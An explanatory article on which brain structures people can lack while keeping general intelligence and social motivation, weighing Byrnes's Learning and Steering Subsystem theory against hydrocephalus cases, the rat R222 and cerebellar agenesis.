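# Which brain structures people can lack while keeping general intelligence and social motivation

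## The question, the parts of the brain, and the proposal that learning and drives are separate

Neurologists have long studied what people can still do when part of the brain never formed, was destroyed by disease or was removed by surgery. Two patients show how widely the results differ. The American woman known in the literature as S.M. has no working amygdala because Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare disorder, calcified both. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that she could not identify fear in photographs of faces, and that people with damage to both amygdalae find strangers more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a middle-aged man with a far larger loss. A stroke had severely damaged one of his cerebral hemispheres, and surgeons then performed a functional hemispherectomy,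 which removes some of the hemisphere's tissue and disconnects the rest. Six years later, the researchers described him as high-functioning.

The loss of a few cubic centimetres changed how one person judges others, while another person got by without nearly half of the forebrain. Which parts can people lack and still have general intelligence, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many domains? Which can they lack and still have social motivation, meaning that they want contact with others and want things to go well for them? The two lists may differ, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks they do. In *Two subsystems* (2026), part of his series on the safety of brain-like AI, he argues that a machine could copy the brain's intelligence without its kindness.

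### The parts of the brain

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick. Perception, language and planning all depend on it. It covers the brain's two hemispheres, each of which handles movement and touch mainly for the opposite side of the body. The corpus callosum, a band of about 200 million nerve fibres, joins the hemispheres.

The hippocampus, a curled strip of cortex on the inner side of each temporal lobe, lets a person form new memories of events. The amygdala, just in front of the hippocampus, receives preprocessed information from every sense and, according to *Memory and Self*, sorts it by its social and biological significance.

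The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in each hemisphere that help select actions and learn from reward. Their main input structure is the striatum, and the pallidum carries much of their output. The thalamus, a paired structure at the centre of the brain, passes signals from the senses to the cortex and between parts of the cortex. The cerebellum lies behind and below the hemispheres and makes up about a tenth of the adult brain by volume. It makes movement smooth and accurate and probably contributes to thought.

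The hypothalamus lies underneath the thalamus. It weighs only a few grams, and it controls hormones and body temperature and plays a large part in hunger, thirst, aggression and sexual desire. The brainstem connects these structures to the spinal cord. It keeps a person breathing and awake, and its upper part, the midbrain, contains many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning from reward.

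Most of these structures come in left and right copies. A patient who has lost one amygdala is therefore very different from S.M., who lost both, and a report of "amygdala damage" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the damage was on the left, the right, or both sides.

### What the tests measure

Most studies of patients equate general intelligence with full-scale IQ. To measure it, a psychologist gives about ten short tests, which for adults usually come from the Wechsler scales. The person defines words, says what two things have in common, copies patterns with blocks, completes visual series, repeats strings of digits and matches symbols against the clock. The psychologist then compares the total with those of people the same age and converts it to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in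 44 scores below 70.

A total IQ score can hide a person's specific strengths and weaknesses. Someone with strong verbal and very weak spatial scores may come out average, and slow hand movements lower the timed scores of a person who reasons well. Few patients took an IQ test before they fell ill, so researchers often have to guess how much the damage lowered their scores. Even with better scoring, the tests would not show how well people set their own problems and goals and decide when to stop, as they must in ordinary life, because the examiner does these things for them.

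Patient EVR, a comptroller at a home-building firm, lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides when surgeons removed a tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports that his cognitive performance was normal afterwards, but he had a severe loss of tact, went bankrupt, and was abandoned by his wife and friends. IQ tests barely measure the ability to find workable solutions to real-world problems, and *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that other patients with vmPFC damage come up with fewer such solutions, especially to social problems.

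Social behaviour also requires a distinction between ability and motivation. Social ability means being able to read faces, infer beliefs and follow conventions, whether or not one cares to. A person can lose some of this ability and keep the motivation. S.M., for example, does not recognise fear in faces, yet according to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* she shows a normal range of emotion in company. High-functioning sociopaths show the opposite pattern. In Byrnes's experience, they can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but do not care about the answers.

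Knowing social rules is different from acting on them. EVR learned the rules and followed them for most of his life, then stopped acting on them after the operation. People with vmPFC damage often disclose private matters to strangers without embarrassment, but still seem to retain their semantic knowledge, the facts that a person can state.

Bad conduct alone does not show whether a patient has lost social motivation or social ability. vmPFC damage also harms social ability. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* lists trouble with inferring other people's thoughts and with recognising fear and disgust. A patient who ignores a friend's distress may not care, or may not have noticed it. Tasks in which people choose whether to give something up measure motivation more directly. *The Amygdala and Politics* cites one such result from people with Urbach-Wiethe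 disease whose damage was confined to the basolateral amygdala on both sides. They were less generous than healthy people, and their generosity fell more steeply as the recipient became more socially distant.

### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes offers a theory of why intelligence and motivation should be separable. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and consists of the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its circuits, and it supplies the innate drives, the sources of reward and aversion from which learned goals develop.

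The Learning Subsystem is distinctive because it "learns from scratch", a phrase Byrnes defines narrowly in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). At first, the outputs of such a structure help the animal no more often than random outputs would, and they become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network that starts from random weights learns from scratch, and an empty flash drive trivially does too.

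This is a weaker claim than the old idea of the blank slate. Genes may still fix the learning rule, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. For Byrnes, the claim would hold even if the cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though he doubts that it does. The lessons also don't have to come from the outside world. For example, a bird could hatch with an inborn standard for good song but without knowing how to sing. It could then learn every note by trial and error, and people would still be right to call the song innate.

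Plasticity, the capacity of neural connections to change, also does not by itself make a circuit a learning algorithm in Byrnes's sense. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, where a single number goes up. A learning algorithm may adjust millions of values together until they capture patterns in the world, and he finds little or nothing of that kind in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

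His reasons for placing each structure vary in strength. He argues from the uniformity of the cortex, where much the same tissue, with local variations, handles vision, speech and planning. This makes sense if one kind of learning algorithm receives different inputs and training signals in different places. He treats the hippocampus as part of the same sheet because its layered structure gradually merges into that of the cortex. The striatum develops from a single embryonic structure and appears to have the same main type of neuron throughout. He splits the amygdala, grouping part of it with the cortex and part with the striatum.

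A more technical argument is based on the cerebellum and parts of the cortex and hippocampus. The cerebellum contains some 50 billion granule cells, more than half of the brain's neurons, which combine incoming signals in many ways. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte specifies each of these connections, and he infers that the fine wiring is random. If so, the cells that receive the combined signals must learn which ones are informative to use them.

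The thalamus and pallidum are hard to classify. Byrnes once counted the whole of both as learning from scratch, but withdrew both claims in 2024. He still thinks the thalamus works largely as part of the cortex's learning algorithm, but it also does other things. He now regards parts of the pallidum as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He therefore revised his estimate for the Learning Subsystem from 96% of brain volume to "more than 90%".

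The Steering Subsystem sends the Learning Subsystem reward signals, error signals and commands that adjust how it learns. Byrnes gives the example of squirrels and people, whose cortices run broadly similar algorithms. If the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards gaining status, the two animals will learn to want different things. On this view, every motivation, including the noble ones, traces back to the Steering Subsystem.

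Circuits fixed by the genes, however, have no direct access to what the cortex has learned. Mice flee from a dark shape expanding in the upper part of the visual field, which is usually a bird of prey. The mouse's visual cortex may well come to represent such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on the individual animal's learning, so genes cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the escape circuit. The brainstem needs its own detector, which is in the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. Byrnes expects the same duplication in the other senses; taste, for instance, has one processing area in the cortex and another in the brainstem.

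A hard-wired circuit can detect a looming hawk, but none could pick out "debt" or "professional reputation". An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a writer who finds the theory persuasive, illustrates the problem with a scientist who feels ashamed after blundering in front of an admired colleague. Something in the brainstem or hypothalamus presumably generates the bad feeling, although nothing there represents "colleague" or "admired".

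Byrnes proposes to solve this with a large set of predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. He places them mainly in the striatum and neighbouring structures. Each receives signals from many neurons that carry learned content and learns to predict one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for crying or for goosebumps. It gives more weight to inputs that improve the prediction and less to the others. After enough experience, just thinking of the blunder triggers the prediction, which the hard-wired circuit can use.

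If Byrnes is right, an injury can change motivation in more than one way. It can destroy a drive at its source, or it can cut the learned link between a drive and the people and situations that would normally engage it. The second kind of injury would be in the Learning Subsystem. The theory therefore isn't refuted by a patient who loses the amygdala or the vmPFC and becomes colder or more reckless, but because it can accommodate such cases, they are also weak tests of it.

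### The evidence for the division, and an objection from neuroscience

If the cortex starts out useless, something else must control a newborn's behaviour. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Behaviour in older infants is much weaker evidence, because by three months a baby has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from how many facts about the brain and mind he has managed to explain while keeping to the assumption. Others have less reason to be persuaded by this, since he both chose the facts and judged the explanations.

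A more concrete argument comes from counting types of cells. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the number of neurons in each brain region with the number of neuron types there. It draws on recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which classify neurons by the genes active in each cell. Most of the neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but the greatest variety of types is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum.

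The number of cell types in a region grows roughly as a power of its number of neurons. In the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus the exponent is below one, so a larger region mostly contains more copies of the same cells. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum it is above one, so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko attribute this difference to the regions' functions. A general learning algorithm benefits from more units of the same design, much as an artificial neural network benefits from more parameters, whereas an inborn behaviour needs specialised parts. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the lower brainstem that activates dozens of head muscles in the right order and adjusts to breathing to keep food out of the airway.

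The counts fit Byrnes's division well. Chen and other colleagues had already reported the pattern in 2023, as Asterisk notes, and the 2026 paper proposes the two subsystems as an explanation. This is not an independent endorsement of Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping during the writing. The data also come from mice. The thalamus is among the regions rich in cell types, which fits Byrnes's decision to remove it from the Learning Subsystem better than his view that it is mainly an adjunct of the cortex. A count of cell types is also little evidence of how those cells connect before experience begins, so a sheet of near-identical units could still start with useful wiring.

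A reader raised that last possibility as an objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. Edges have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes, so the reader asked why evolution would not equip the visual cortex to detect them from the start. The reader cited experiments on animals whose eyelids had been kept shut. Although these animals had never seen anything, researchers found neurons in their cortex that already responded to lines of a particular orientation. The reader added that connections between the layers of the cortex are not random, and that sensory maps have the same regular structure in species that diverged up to 64 million years ago.

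Byrnes replied that a head start can come from the architecture and the learning rule. Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, favour local patterns because of how engineers connect them, even though they begin with random weights. He also asked whether the finding held in animals without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open and could act as practice data. The reader's answer partly supported him, since blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes.

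The reader still maintained that there is no moment when the cortex is "initialised" and ready to begin learning, because genes, spontaneous activity and the growth and pruning of connections all shape it at once as it develops. Much of the dispute is over whether a cortex that trains before birth on patterns generated by its own body counts as learning from scratch. Byrnes says it does. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who believe in inborn cognitive modules, would reject learning from scratch for broader reasons, and Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details.

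The argument over edge detectors weakens Byrnes's proposal less than it seems to, at least on the question of which brain structures people can lack. A visual cortex partly prepared to see lines is still not a source of hunger or sympathy. Finding an innate social drive that originates in the cortex or amygdala would weaken the proposal, because removing that tissue would then abolish the drive even if the hypothalamus and brainstem were intact.

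## What a missing structure can and cannot show, with hydrocephalus as the test case

If a person lacks a brain structure but can still do something, such as solve unfamiliar problems or care about a friend, the structure is not necessary for that ability in that person. It may still contribute to the ability in everyone else. A man who has lost his right hand may learn to write well with his left, but other right-handed people still write with their right hands.

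If a person lacks both structure X and function F, they needed either X or something lost along with it for F. A stroke that destroys X, for example, usually destroys some neighbouring structures too. If X never formed, the person may have needed it only in childhood, while learning F, so someone who lost X as an adult might keep F.

The firmest conclusion comes from a person who lacks structure X but keeps function F, because one such case refutes the claim that nobody can have F without X. This holds only if X is really missing and F is really intact. Both are in doubt in the most famous cases, people with hydrocephalus who supposedly lived well with hardly any brain.

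### Dissociations

Neurologists speak of a dissociation when a patient loses one function and keeps another. EVR, the comptroller with vmPFC damage, lost his tact but still did well on cognitive tests. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or tact may simply be harder, so that any injury of that size would have harmed it first.

A double dissociation, a pair of patients with opposite patterns, answers this objection. Some people with brain injuries cannot recognise faces but have little trouble with objects, and a few others recognise faces but not objects, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns. The counterpart to EVR would be a patient whose injury lowered general intelligence but left them as fond of company and as concerned for others as before.

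Even a double dissociation does not prove that each function has its own piece of tissue. In 1995 the cognitive scientist David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to pronounce words by way of their meaning. Some lesions mainly affected abstract words and others mainly affected concrete ones, although the network had no separate component for either. Lesions of equal severity also had quite different effects, so it is risky to draw conclusions from one patient.

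### What weakens the inference

Part of a structure described as missing often remains. Fisher and colleagues' patient kept part of his disconnected hemisphere, and a tumour or stroke rarely follows a structure's borders exactly. If the damage is on one side only, the copy on the other side may be enough to preserve the function.

Other tissue may also take over the work of X, or the person may find another way to do the task. Gwern, in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, gives the example of illiterate adults who hide it for years by telephoning instead of writing, guessing, and getting other people to read for them. Someone watching their daily lives could easily conclude that they can read. *“Is Your Brain Really Necessary?”, Revisited* (2015), by the pseudonymous neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic, drew a comment from the neuropsychologist Rex Jung. He said that the brain often adapts to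 slow damage with few obvious problems, but that detailed testing can still find deficits.

The age at which a person loses X also matters. According to *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind*, researchers have seen the most impressive reorganisation mainly in young children, and many concluded that it requires an immature brain. A person who never had X shows whether a mind can develop without it, whereas an adult who loses X shows whether a developed mind can keep working without it. The person who never had X is the closer comparison for someone designing a machine that must learn everything from the start.

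Injuries also cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. In earlier experiments, macaques became less afraid of snakes, and worse at adjusting when the rewarded object changed, after surgeons used suction to remove their orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues instead injected a toxin that kills neurons but spares passing fibres, and their monkeys had neither problem. Surgery and strokes cut fibres in people too, so some of the losses in a patient like EVR may have occurred because intact regions were disconnected.

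Finally, doctors write up surprising cases and journals publish them, while a man who loses much of his brain and becomes severely disabled usually goes unreported. In *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, the anthropologist John Hawks compares this to studying only people who walk away unhurt when their cars roll over. He points out that a researcher with such a sample could conclude that rollovers are harmless, or even that seat belts are dangerous.

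### One patient against a small group

Even a careful examination of a single patient raises a statistical problem when few healthy people have taken the same test. IQ tests largely avoid this because their publishers give them to thousands of people to establish the norms. For a newer task, such as one that measures generosity, a researcher may have only ten healthy volunteers for comparison. If the researcher simply calculates how many standard deviations the patient falls below the volunteers' mean, they are treating the mean and standard deviation of ten people as if they were those of the whole population.

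The psychologists John Crawford and David Howell proposed a correction in 1998. If the patient scores x, and n controls have mean m and standard deviation s, then

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

The researcher compares the result to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root allows for error in the estimated mean. The t distribution has fatter tails than the normal curve, which allows for error in the estimated standard deviation. The test assumes that healthy people's scores are roughly normally distributed.

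Suppose the patient scores 30, and ten controls have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The naive calculation gives z = (30 − 50)/10 = −2, which implies that about 2.3% of healthy people would score as low as the patient. The corrected calculation divides −20 by 10 × √1.1, or about 10.49, which gives t ≈ −1.91 with 9 degrees of freedom and raises the estimate to about 4.4%. With a conventional two-sided threshold of 5% (2.5% in each tail), only the naive result counts as a deficit. With five controls instead of ten, the corrected estimate would be about 7%.

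A small control group also makes it easy to miss a real deficit. A patient who scores 1.5 standard deviations below the mean has done worse than about 93% of healthy people, yet is still classed as normal. To establish a dissociation, the researcher has to show that the gap between a patient's scores on two tasks is unusual among healthy people, not just that one score falls slightly below the threshold and the other slightly above it.

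### Lorber's mathematics student

The brain contains connected cavities, the ventricles, which hold cerebrospinal fluid. In hydrocephalus, too much fluid collects there, often because something blocks its flow, and the swelling ventricles press the surrounding tissue outward. In infants, whose skull bones have not yet fused, the head also enlarges. Surgeons usually treat it with a shunt, a tube that drains the excess fluid. Bramall, Anton and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating the ventricles*, put the incidence at one in 500 to 1,000 births in the United States, which comes to several thousand babies a year.

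The British paediatrician John Lorber scanned hundreds of patients with hydrocephalus using CT, which became available in the 1970s. His results became famous in 1980, when the journalist Roger Lewin described them in *Science* under the title "Is your brain really necessary?" Lorber told Lewin about a student with an IQ of 126, a first-class degree in mathematics and a normal social life who had "virtually no brain". The student appeared to have a millimetre or so of tissue between the ventricles and the brain's surface, where most people have about 4.5 centimetres. Lorber could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150, but thought it was nowhere near the usual 1.5 kilograms.

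According to Lewin, fluid filled 95% of the skull in just under a tenth of the patients. Many in this group were severely disabled, but half had IQs above 100.

Hawks doubts the measurements because a CT scanner of the time could barely resolve a millimetre. Fluid also presses unequally on different parts of the brain, so a uniform layer that thin would be very odd. Healthy cortex averages only about 2 millimetres thick by his figures, so most of the missing thickness would have been white matter, the fibres that connect regions. A stretched cortex can also be thin without having lost much of its volume. Gwern similarly argues that a skull that is 95% fluid could contain more than 5% of the normal number of neurons, because the head may be larger and the remaining tissue denser.

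Hawks's weakest objection is that it is mathematically implausible for half of the most severely affected group to have had IQs above 100. Half of the general population scores above 100, so the figure would mean only that severe hydrocephalus left the typical score unchanged. That would be remarkable, especially in a group with many severely disabled members, but not impossible.

Lorber wrote about the student in a 1983 book chapter, and his 1984 paper with P. H. Jackson estimated the brain volumes of some of his patients, although Gwern believed that Lorber and his associates had never published their data and Neuroskeptic wrote that the observations had not appeared in a scientific journal. *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning* (Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson, 2017) describes both publications. The student's brain had about 56% of the normal volume, or roughly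 840 grams if a normal brain weighs 1.5 kilograms. That is more than five times Lorber's higher guess in 1980.

Jackson and Lorber warned that their measurements included structures other than the hemispheres, so the hemispheres had probably shrunk more than the brain as a whole. Even so, a student with a little over half the usual brain volume is much less mysterious than one with a twentieth. A five-year-old girl with extreme hydrocephalus and an IQ of 123 had about 61% of the normal volume. Six patients with less extreme hydrocephalus had between 70% and 90%.

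In the later publications, Lorber also changed the student's IQ to 130 and counted only 16 of 687 patients as extreme, meaning that fluid appeared to fill more than 90% of the skull. Half of that group is eight people, whereas Lewin's percentages had suggested about thirty.

Hawks doubted that a doctor would order a brain scan merely because a student had a large head, and he was right to suspect another reason. According to Nahm and colleagues, the student saw a doctor at 20 about "problems of endocrine maturation", and from the age of 23 he had occasional epileptic seizures. The hypothalamus controls the hormones of puberty, so pressure on it could explain the endocrine problems. Lorber had suggested that patients with hydrocephalus can live normally because the condition relatively spares the deep structures of the brain. If the hypothalamus caused the student's hormonal problems, at least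 one of those structures was affected.

Selection may partly explain such a patient. Suppose hydrocephalus lowered the average IQ by 20 points and left the spread unchanged. About one patient in 900 would still score above 126, so finding one among 687 would not be surprising. Finding one among the 16 extreme cases would be much more surprising. However, nobody had diagnosed the student's hydrocephalus in childhood, and people whose hydrocephalus goes unnoticed until adulthood are mostly those it has harmed little. Including them in a sample exaggerates how well patients do.

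### Compressed tissue and ordinary patients

Lorber's infant patients are good evidence that hydrocephalus can squeeze brain tissue without destroying it. Nahm and colleagues report that 54 of them had at most 10 millimetres of tissue around the ventricles. After being given a shunt, 21 of these children showed no further sign of hydrocephalus. One boy had 3 millimetres of tissue at seven weeks old and an IQ of 135 at ten. An infant brain can hardly have regrown most of its neurons. Experiments on cats suggest a simpler explanation. Hawks recounts that when surgeons relieved the pressure, the stretched fibres shortened and the tissue thickened again, but the animals did not replace what they had lost.

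A thin layer of brain tissue in infancy also does not predict a low IQ very well. In 1981 Maureen Dennis and colleagues found no relation between the thickness of children's brain tissue before treatment and their later intelligence. *Asymptomatic ventriculomegaly in myelomeningocele* compares patients with spina bifida, a malformation of the spine that often causes hydrocephalus, at hospitals with different policies on shunts. Patients from the hospital that used fewer shunts did as well as the others or better, for example in reading and calculation. Shunts often fail and need further surgery, so this result may reflect the drawbacks of the treatment as much as the harmlessness of large ventricles.

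Hydrocephalus damages the brain, mainly its white matter. Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the lesions of 241 patients against their IQ scores, in a study summarised in Memory Key's *Intelligence & the brain*. They found that general intelligence depended on a network in the frontal and parietal lobes, and that the fibres connecting its parts were critical. If that is right, people who lose much of their white matter should tend to have trouble thinking, and people with hydrocephalus often do. *Hydrocephalus-induced central hypothalamic-pituitary-thyroid axis dysfunction* lists poor attention, slow processing, weak working memory and difficulty with planning and self-control among their common problems. In *Cognition and emotional distress in middle-aged and older adults with spina bifida*, most participants scored in the normal range, but those with hydrocephalus did worse than those without.

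Nobody knows how common high-functioning adults with very large ventricles are. Darie, Pitteri and colleagues (2023, *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023*) began testing 30 adults with long-standing enlarged ventricles because objective data on such people were lacking.

### The civil servant and the retracted paper

In 2007 the French doctors Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier published a second famous case, *Brain of a white-collar worker*, in *The Lancet*. Their patient was a 44-year-old civil servant, married with two children, who had come to them with weakness in his left leg. Doctors had given him a shunt in infancy and revised it when he was 14. His scan showed enormous ventricles surrounded by a thin layer of tissue. His IQ was 75, with a verbal score of 84 and a performance score of 70. About one person in twenty scores below 75. Another operation on the shunt cured the weakness in his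 leg, but a reader's account on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports notes no apparent improvement in his thinking.

The case shows that a man with a badly distorted brain can hold a job and raise a family, but it does not show that he kept his full intelligence, and nobody knows what his IQ would have been without hydrocephalus. Later accounts left out the low score and stated the loss of tissue with more certainty. Feuillet had only estimated by eye that the brain had shrunk by more than 50 to 75%. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* refers to a man, apparently the same one, who lived a "completely normal life" although he lacked 75% of his brain. A 2016 headline raised the figure to 90%.

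An empty space on a scan is not enough to show that a structure is missing. This man's scans show neither the amygdala nor the thalamus in its usual place, but Nahm and colleagues, citing Pelletier, say the fluid had most likely pushed both outward along with the cortex.

A third case is worthless as evidence. In 2012 the Brazilian neurosurgeon de Oliveira and colleagues published scans of a supposedly normal adult with huge ventricles, next to scans of a severely disabled patient whose ventricles looked much the same. The journal retracted the paper four years later, with the agreement of de Oliveira and colleagues. Its notice, *Retraction* (2016), states that the images were an integral part of the article, had not come from their laboratories, and lacked proper attribution. Nahm and colleagues think the paper probably described the French civil servant again, in which case people who cited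 both cases counted one man twice.

### Forsdyke's defence

In *Long-term memory* (2014), the biochemist Donald Forsdyke, the best-known defender of Lorber's claims, called the French and Brazilian reports "two independent confirmations" of Lorber. One of them was later retracted, and the other described a man whose IQ was about 50 points below the student's.

Forsdyke reasons that if the brain stores memories in its tissue, a person with very little brain tissue should have little memory. Yet some people live normally with about 5% of the usual amount. Other scientists explain this by spare capacity or plasticity, but both must have limits, and 5% seems beyond any plausible one. In *Wittgenstein’s Certainty is Uncertain* (2015), Forsdyke therefore asks readers to consider that the brain may hold memories in some unknown subatomic form, or that memories may be stored outside the body, as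 a computer stores files in the cloud.

Forsdyke is right that compensation must have limits and that nobody knows where they are. But his case for looking outside the brain for memory storage depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, which comes from the space that fluid takes up on a scan. Lorber's own estimate for his most famous patient was 56%. Forsdyke acknowledges that Lorber tested his patients' IQs but not their long-term memories, and that there are no post-mortem studies of the tissue. In 2014 he said that he too would bet that memories are stored inside the brain.

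Neuroskeptic replied that in the scans Forsdyke printed, most of the grey matter appeared to be present and in the right place, with a band of white matter still attached. On this reading, the puzzle was how a person could manage with so little white matter. That seems sensible, but the scans came from the paper that the journal later retracted, so it is unclear whose brains they show or how well those people functioned.

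Nahm and colleagues, whose work the Society for Psychical Research funded, are also sympathetic to unconventional explanations, but they offer better cases. One is a 44-year-old woman with very severe hydrocephalus whom Joseph Masdeu and colleagues studied. She had an IQ of 98, worked as an administrator for a government agency and spoke seven languages. Critics of Lorber have no good reason to deny that such people exist. People like her show that ordinary intelligence is possible with a brain of very unusual shape and probably much less white matter than normal, but they are not examples of people who lack a particular structure.

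Gwern and Hawks both argue from evolution. The brain uses about 20 of the body's 100 watts, so if most of it were useless, natural selection should have favoured people with smaller brains. This argument counts strongly against the idea that most brain tissue does nothing, but only weakly against the idea that a person in a modern country, with schools, surgeons and enough to eat, could manage with considerably less.

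Gwern also compares the brain with artificial neural networks. Engineers can often remove a large share of a trained network's connections with little loss of performance, but a network that starts at the smaller size usually learns less well. Likewise, a large brain could be important for learning even if an adult could later do without much of it. The comparison fits an adult who loses tissue better than it fits Lorber's student. His family's photographs suggest that he had hydrocephalus from early in life, so he would have learned mathematics after it had already affected his brain.

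### The rat R222

The best anatomical evidence comes from a rat. Researchers at Northeastern University in Boston were scanning twelve two-year-old rats, an age comparable to about 70 in humans, when they found that one, R222, had extreme hydrocephalus. They had noticed nothing unusual about its weight or health. *Life without a brain* (Ferris, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the animal's scans, behavioural tests and subsequent brain tissue examination.

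On the scans, the researchers could not identify the hippocampus, the amygdala or the main part of the striatum, and the visual and auditory areas of the cortex had thinned to a ribbon. But when they stained the tissue for particular chemical messengers, they found the striatum and hippocampus, misshapen and out of place. The prefrontal and motor areas of the cortex looked intact. Despite the paper's title, R222 had nearly all of its cortex. Because the skull had expanded, the cortex had stretched over a larger surface, and its total volume was only 7% less than in rats of the same age.

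R222 kept its balance on a narrow beam and a turning rod as well as the other rats. In a maze that tests spatial memory, its time to find the exit and the directness of its path were within the normal range, although it explored in an unusual way and spent most of the time resting in one place. Crawford and Howell designed their test for comparing one individual with a small group, such as R222 with the 11 other rats. With a one-sided threshold of 5%, R222 would have had to score about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean to count as impaired, so these comparisons could have missed a substantial deficit.

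When the researchers put two objects in its enclosure, R222 huddled in a corner and approached neither, while all the healthy rats explored them, a difference that was plain without statistics. Ferris and colleagues suggest anxiety or a loss of goal-directed behaviour as the explanation. R222 also moved unusually well for a rat with hydrocephalus. *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats* reports that young rats with hydrocephalus induced by an injection of kaolin, a fine clay, moved about less in an open space. None of R222's behavioural tests involved another rat, so they give no information about its social motivation.

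## The cerebellum

Hydrocephalus mostly displaces and compresses brain tissue, but a few people have grown up without a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. The cerebellum never develops or is destroyed early in pregnancy, and fluid fills the space at the back of the skull. These people lack only a tenth of the brain's volume but most of its neurons. The writer Sarah Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* puts the cerebellum's share of neurons at 80%. According to Psychology Wiki, it has about 3.6 times as many neurons as the neocortex, or 78% of the two combined. Byrnes and NPR's *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role in Thought And Emotion* (2015) give a figure of half or a little more, which is too low.

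### What the cerebellum computes

Nerves carry signals slowly, and Constantin notes that people take hundreds of milliseconds to perceive something consciously. By the time someone sees that their hand is off course, it has already moved further. According to a widely held theory, the cerebellum compensates for this delay. It receives a copy of each command the motor cortex sends to the muscles and predicts the sensory signals that will follow, so the brain can correct a movement before the real signals arrive.

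The circuit is much the same throughout the cerebellum. Signals from the rest of the brain arrive along mossy fibres and excite the granule cells. Each granule cell has a thin branch, called a parallel fibre, that excites the Purkinje cells, large neurons found only in the cerebellum. The Purkinje cells inhibit the deep nuclei, clusters of neurons in the core of the cerebellum that send its output to the rest of the brain. Other cells inhibit this pathway at several points, but signals rarely loop back, so they pass through quickly. A second input, the climbing fibres, reaches the Purkinje cells directly. It acts as a teaching signal, firing when an event occurs that the cell's activity should have predicted, such as a puff of air to the eye.

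Constantin describes a 2007 Swedish experiment that recorded this learning in single cells. The researchers disconnected ferrets' cerebrums from the brainstem and cerebellum, then used electrodes to stimulate the mossy fibres just before the climbing fibres. After training, the Purkinje cells paused their firing when the mossy fibres alone were stimulated. In an intact animal, that pause makes the eye blink. The cells also learned the timing, pausing later if the interval between the two stimuli had been longer in training.

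Byrnes extends the idea to signals unrelated to movement. If a neuron in the cortex usually fires 0.3 seconds after a certain pattern of activity, he thinks the cerebellum learns the pattern and sends the same signal to the same place as soon as the pattern appears, though it is occasionally wrong. He compares this to a delay line with a negative delay. In mice, about 50 Purkinje cells work together as one predictor. The human cerebellum has about 15 million Purkinje cells, so he guesses that people have about 300,000 predictors.

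Most neuroscientists agree that the cerebellum learns from an error signal, but they disagree about what counts as an error. Byrnes finds "motor error" unsatisfying because it does not explain how the cerebellum could know that a movement was wrong. In his account, the cerebellum predicts a signal that either arrives a moment later or does not, so nothing has to judge the movement. Chris Miall and colleagues proposed a similar theory in 1993. Critics objected that a synapse can link a prediction to a late signal only if the delay is under about 200 milliseconds. Byrnes replies that this is plenty of time for a signal from the toes, and that later experiments suggest the limit is not strict. He has not simulated his version of the theory.

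If the cerebellum mainly compensates for slow neurons, a machine with faster wiring may not need one, and a person without one should be able to do most things, but slowly and clumsily. Jonathan Keleher, an American born without a cerebellum, was 33 when NPR interviewed him. Soon after getting his driving licence, he wrecked his father's car at a busy junction because he couldn't keep track of the bus behind him and the passing cars quickly enough, and he no longer drives.

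One simple kind of learning seems to be impossible without a cerebellum. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, tried to train a 26-year-old woman with complete cerebellar agenesis to blink at a signal that regularly came before an unpleasant stimulus. After a week, she had not learned to. She also reproduced time intervals less accurately than 12 people of her age, making very short ones too long and those lasting seconds too short. HK, a German woman with almost no cerebellum, also had trouble with eyeblink conditioning. Compensation therefore has limits, although few people would miss this ability in daily life.

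### Adults who have lived without one

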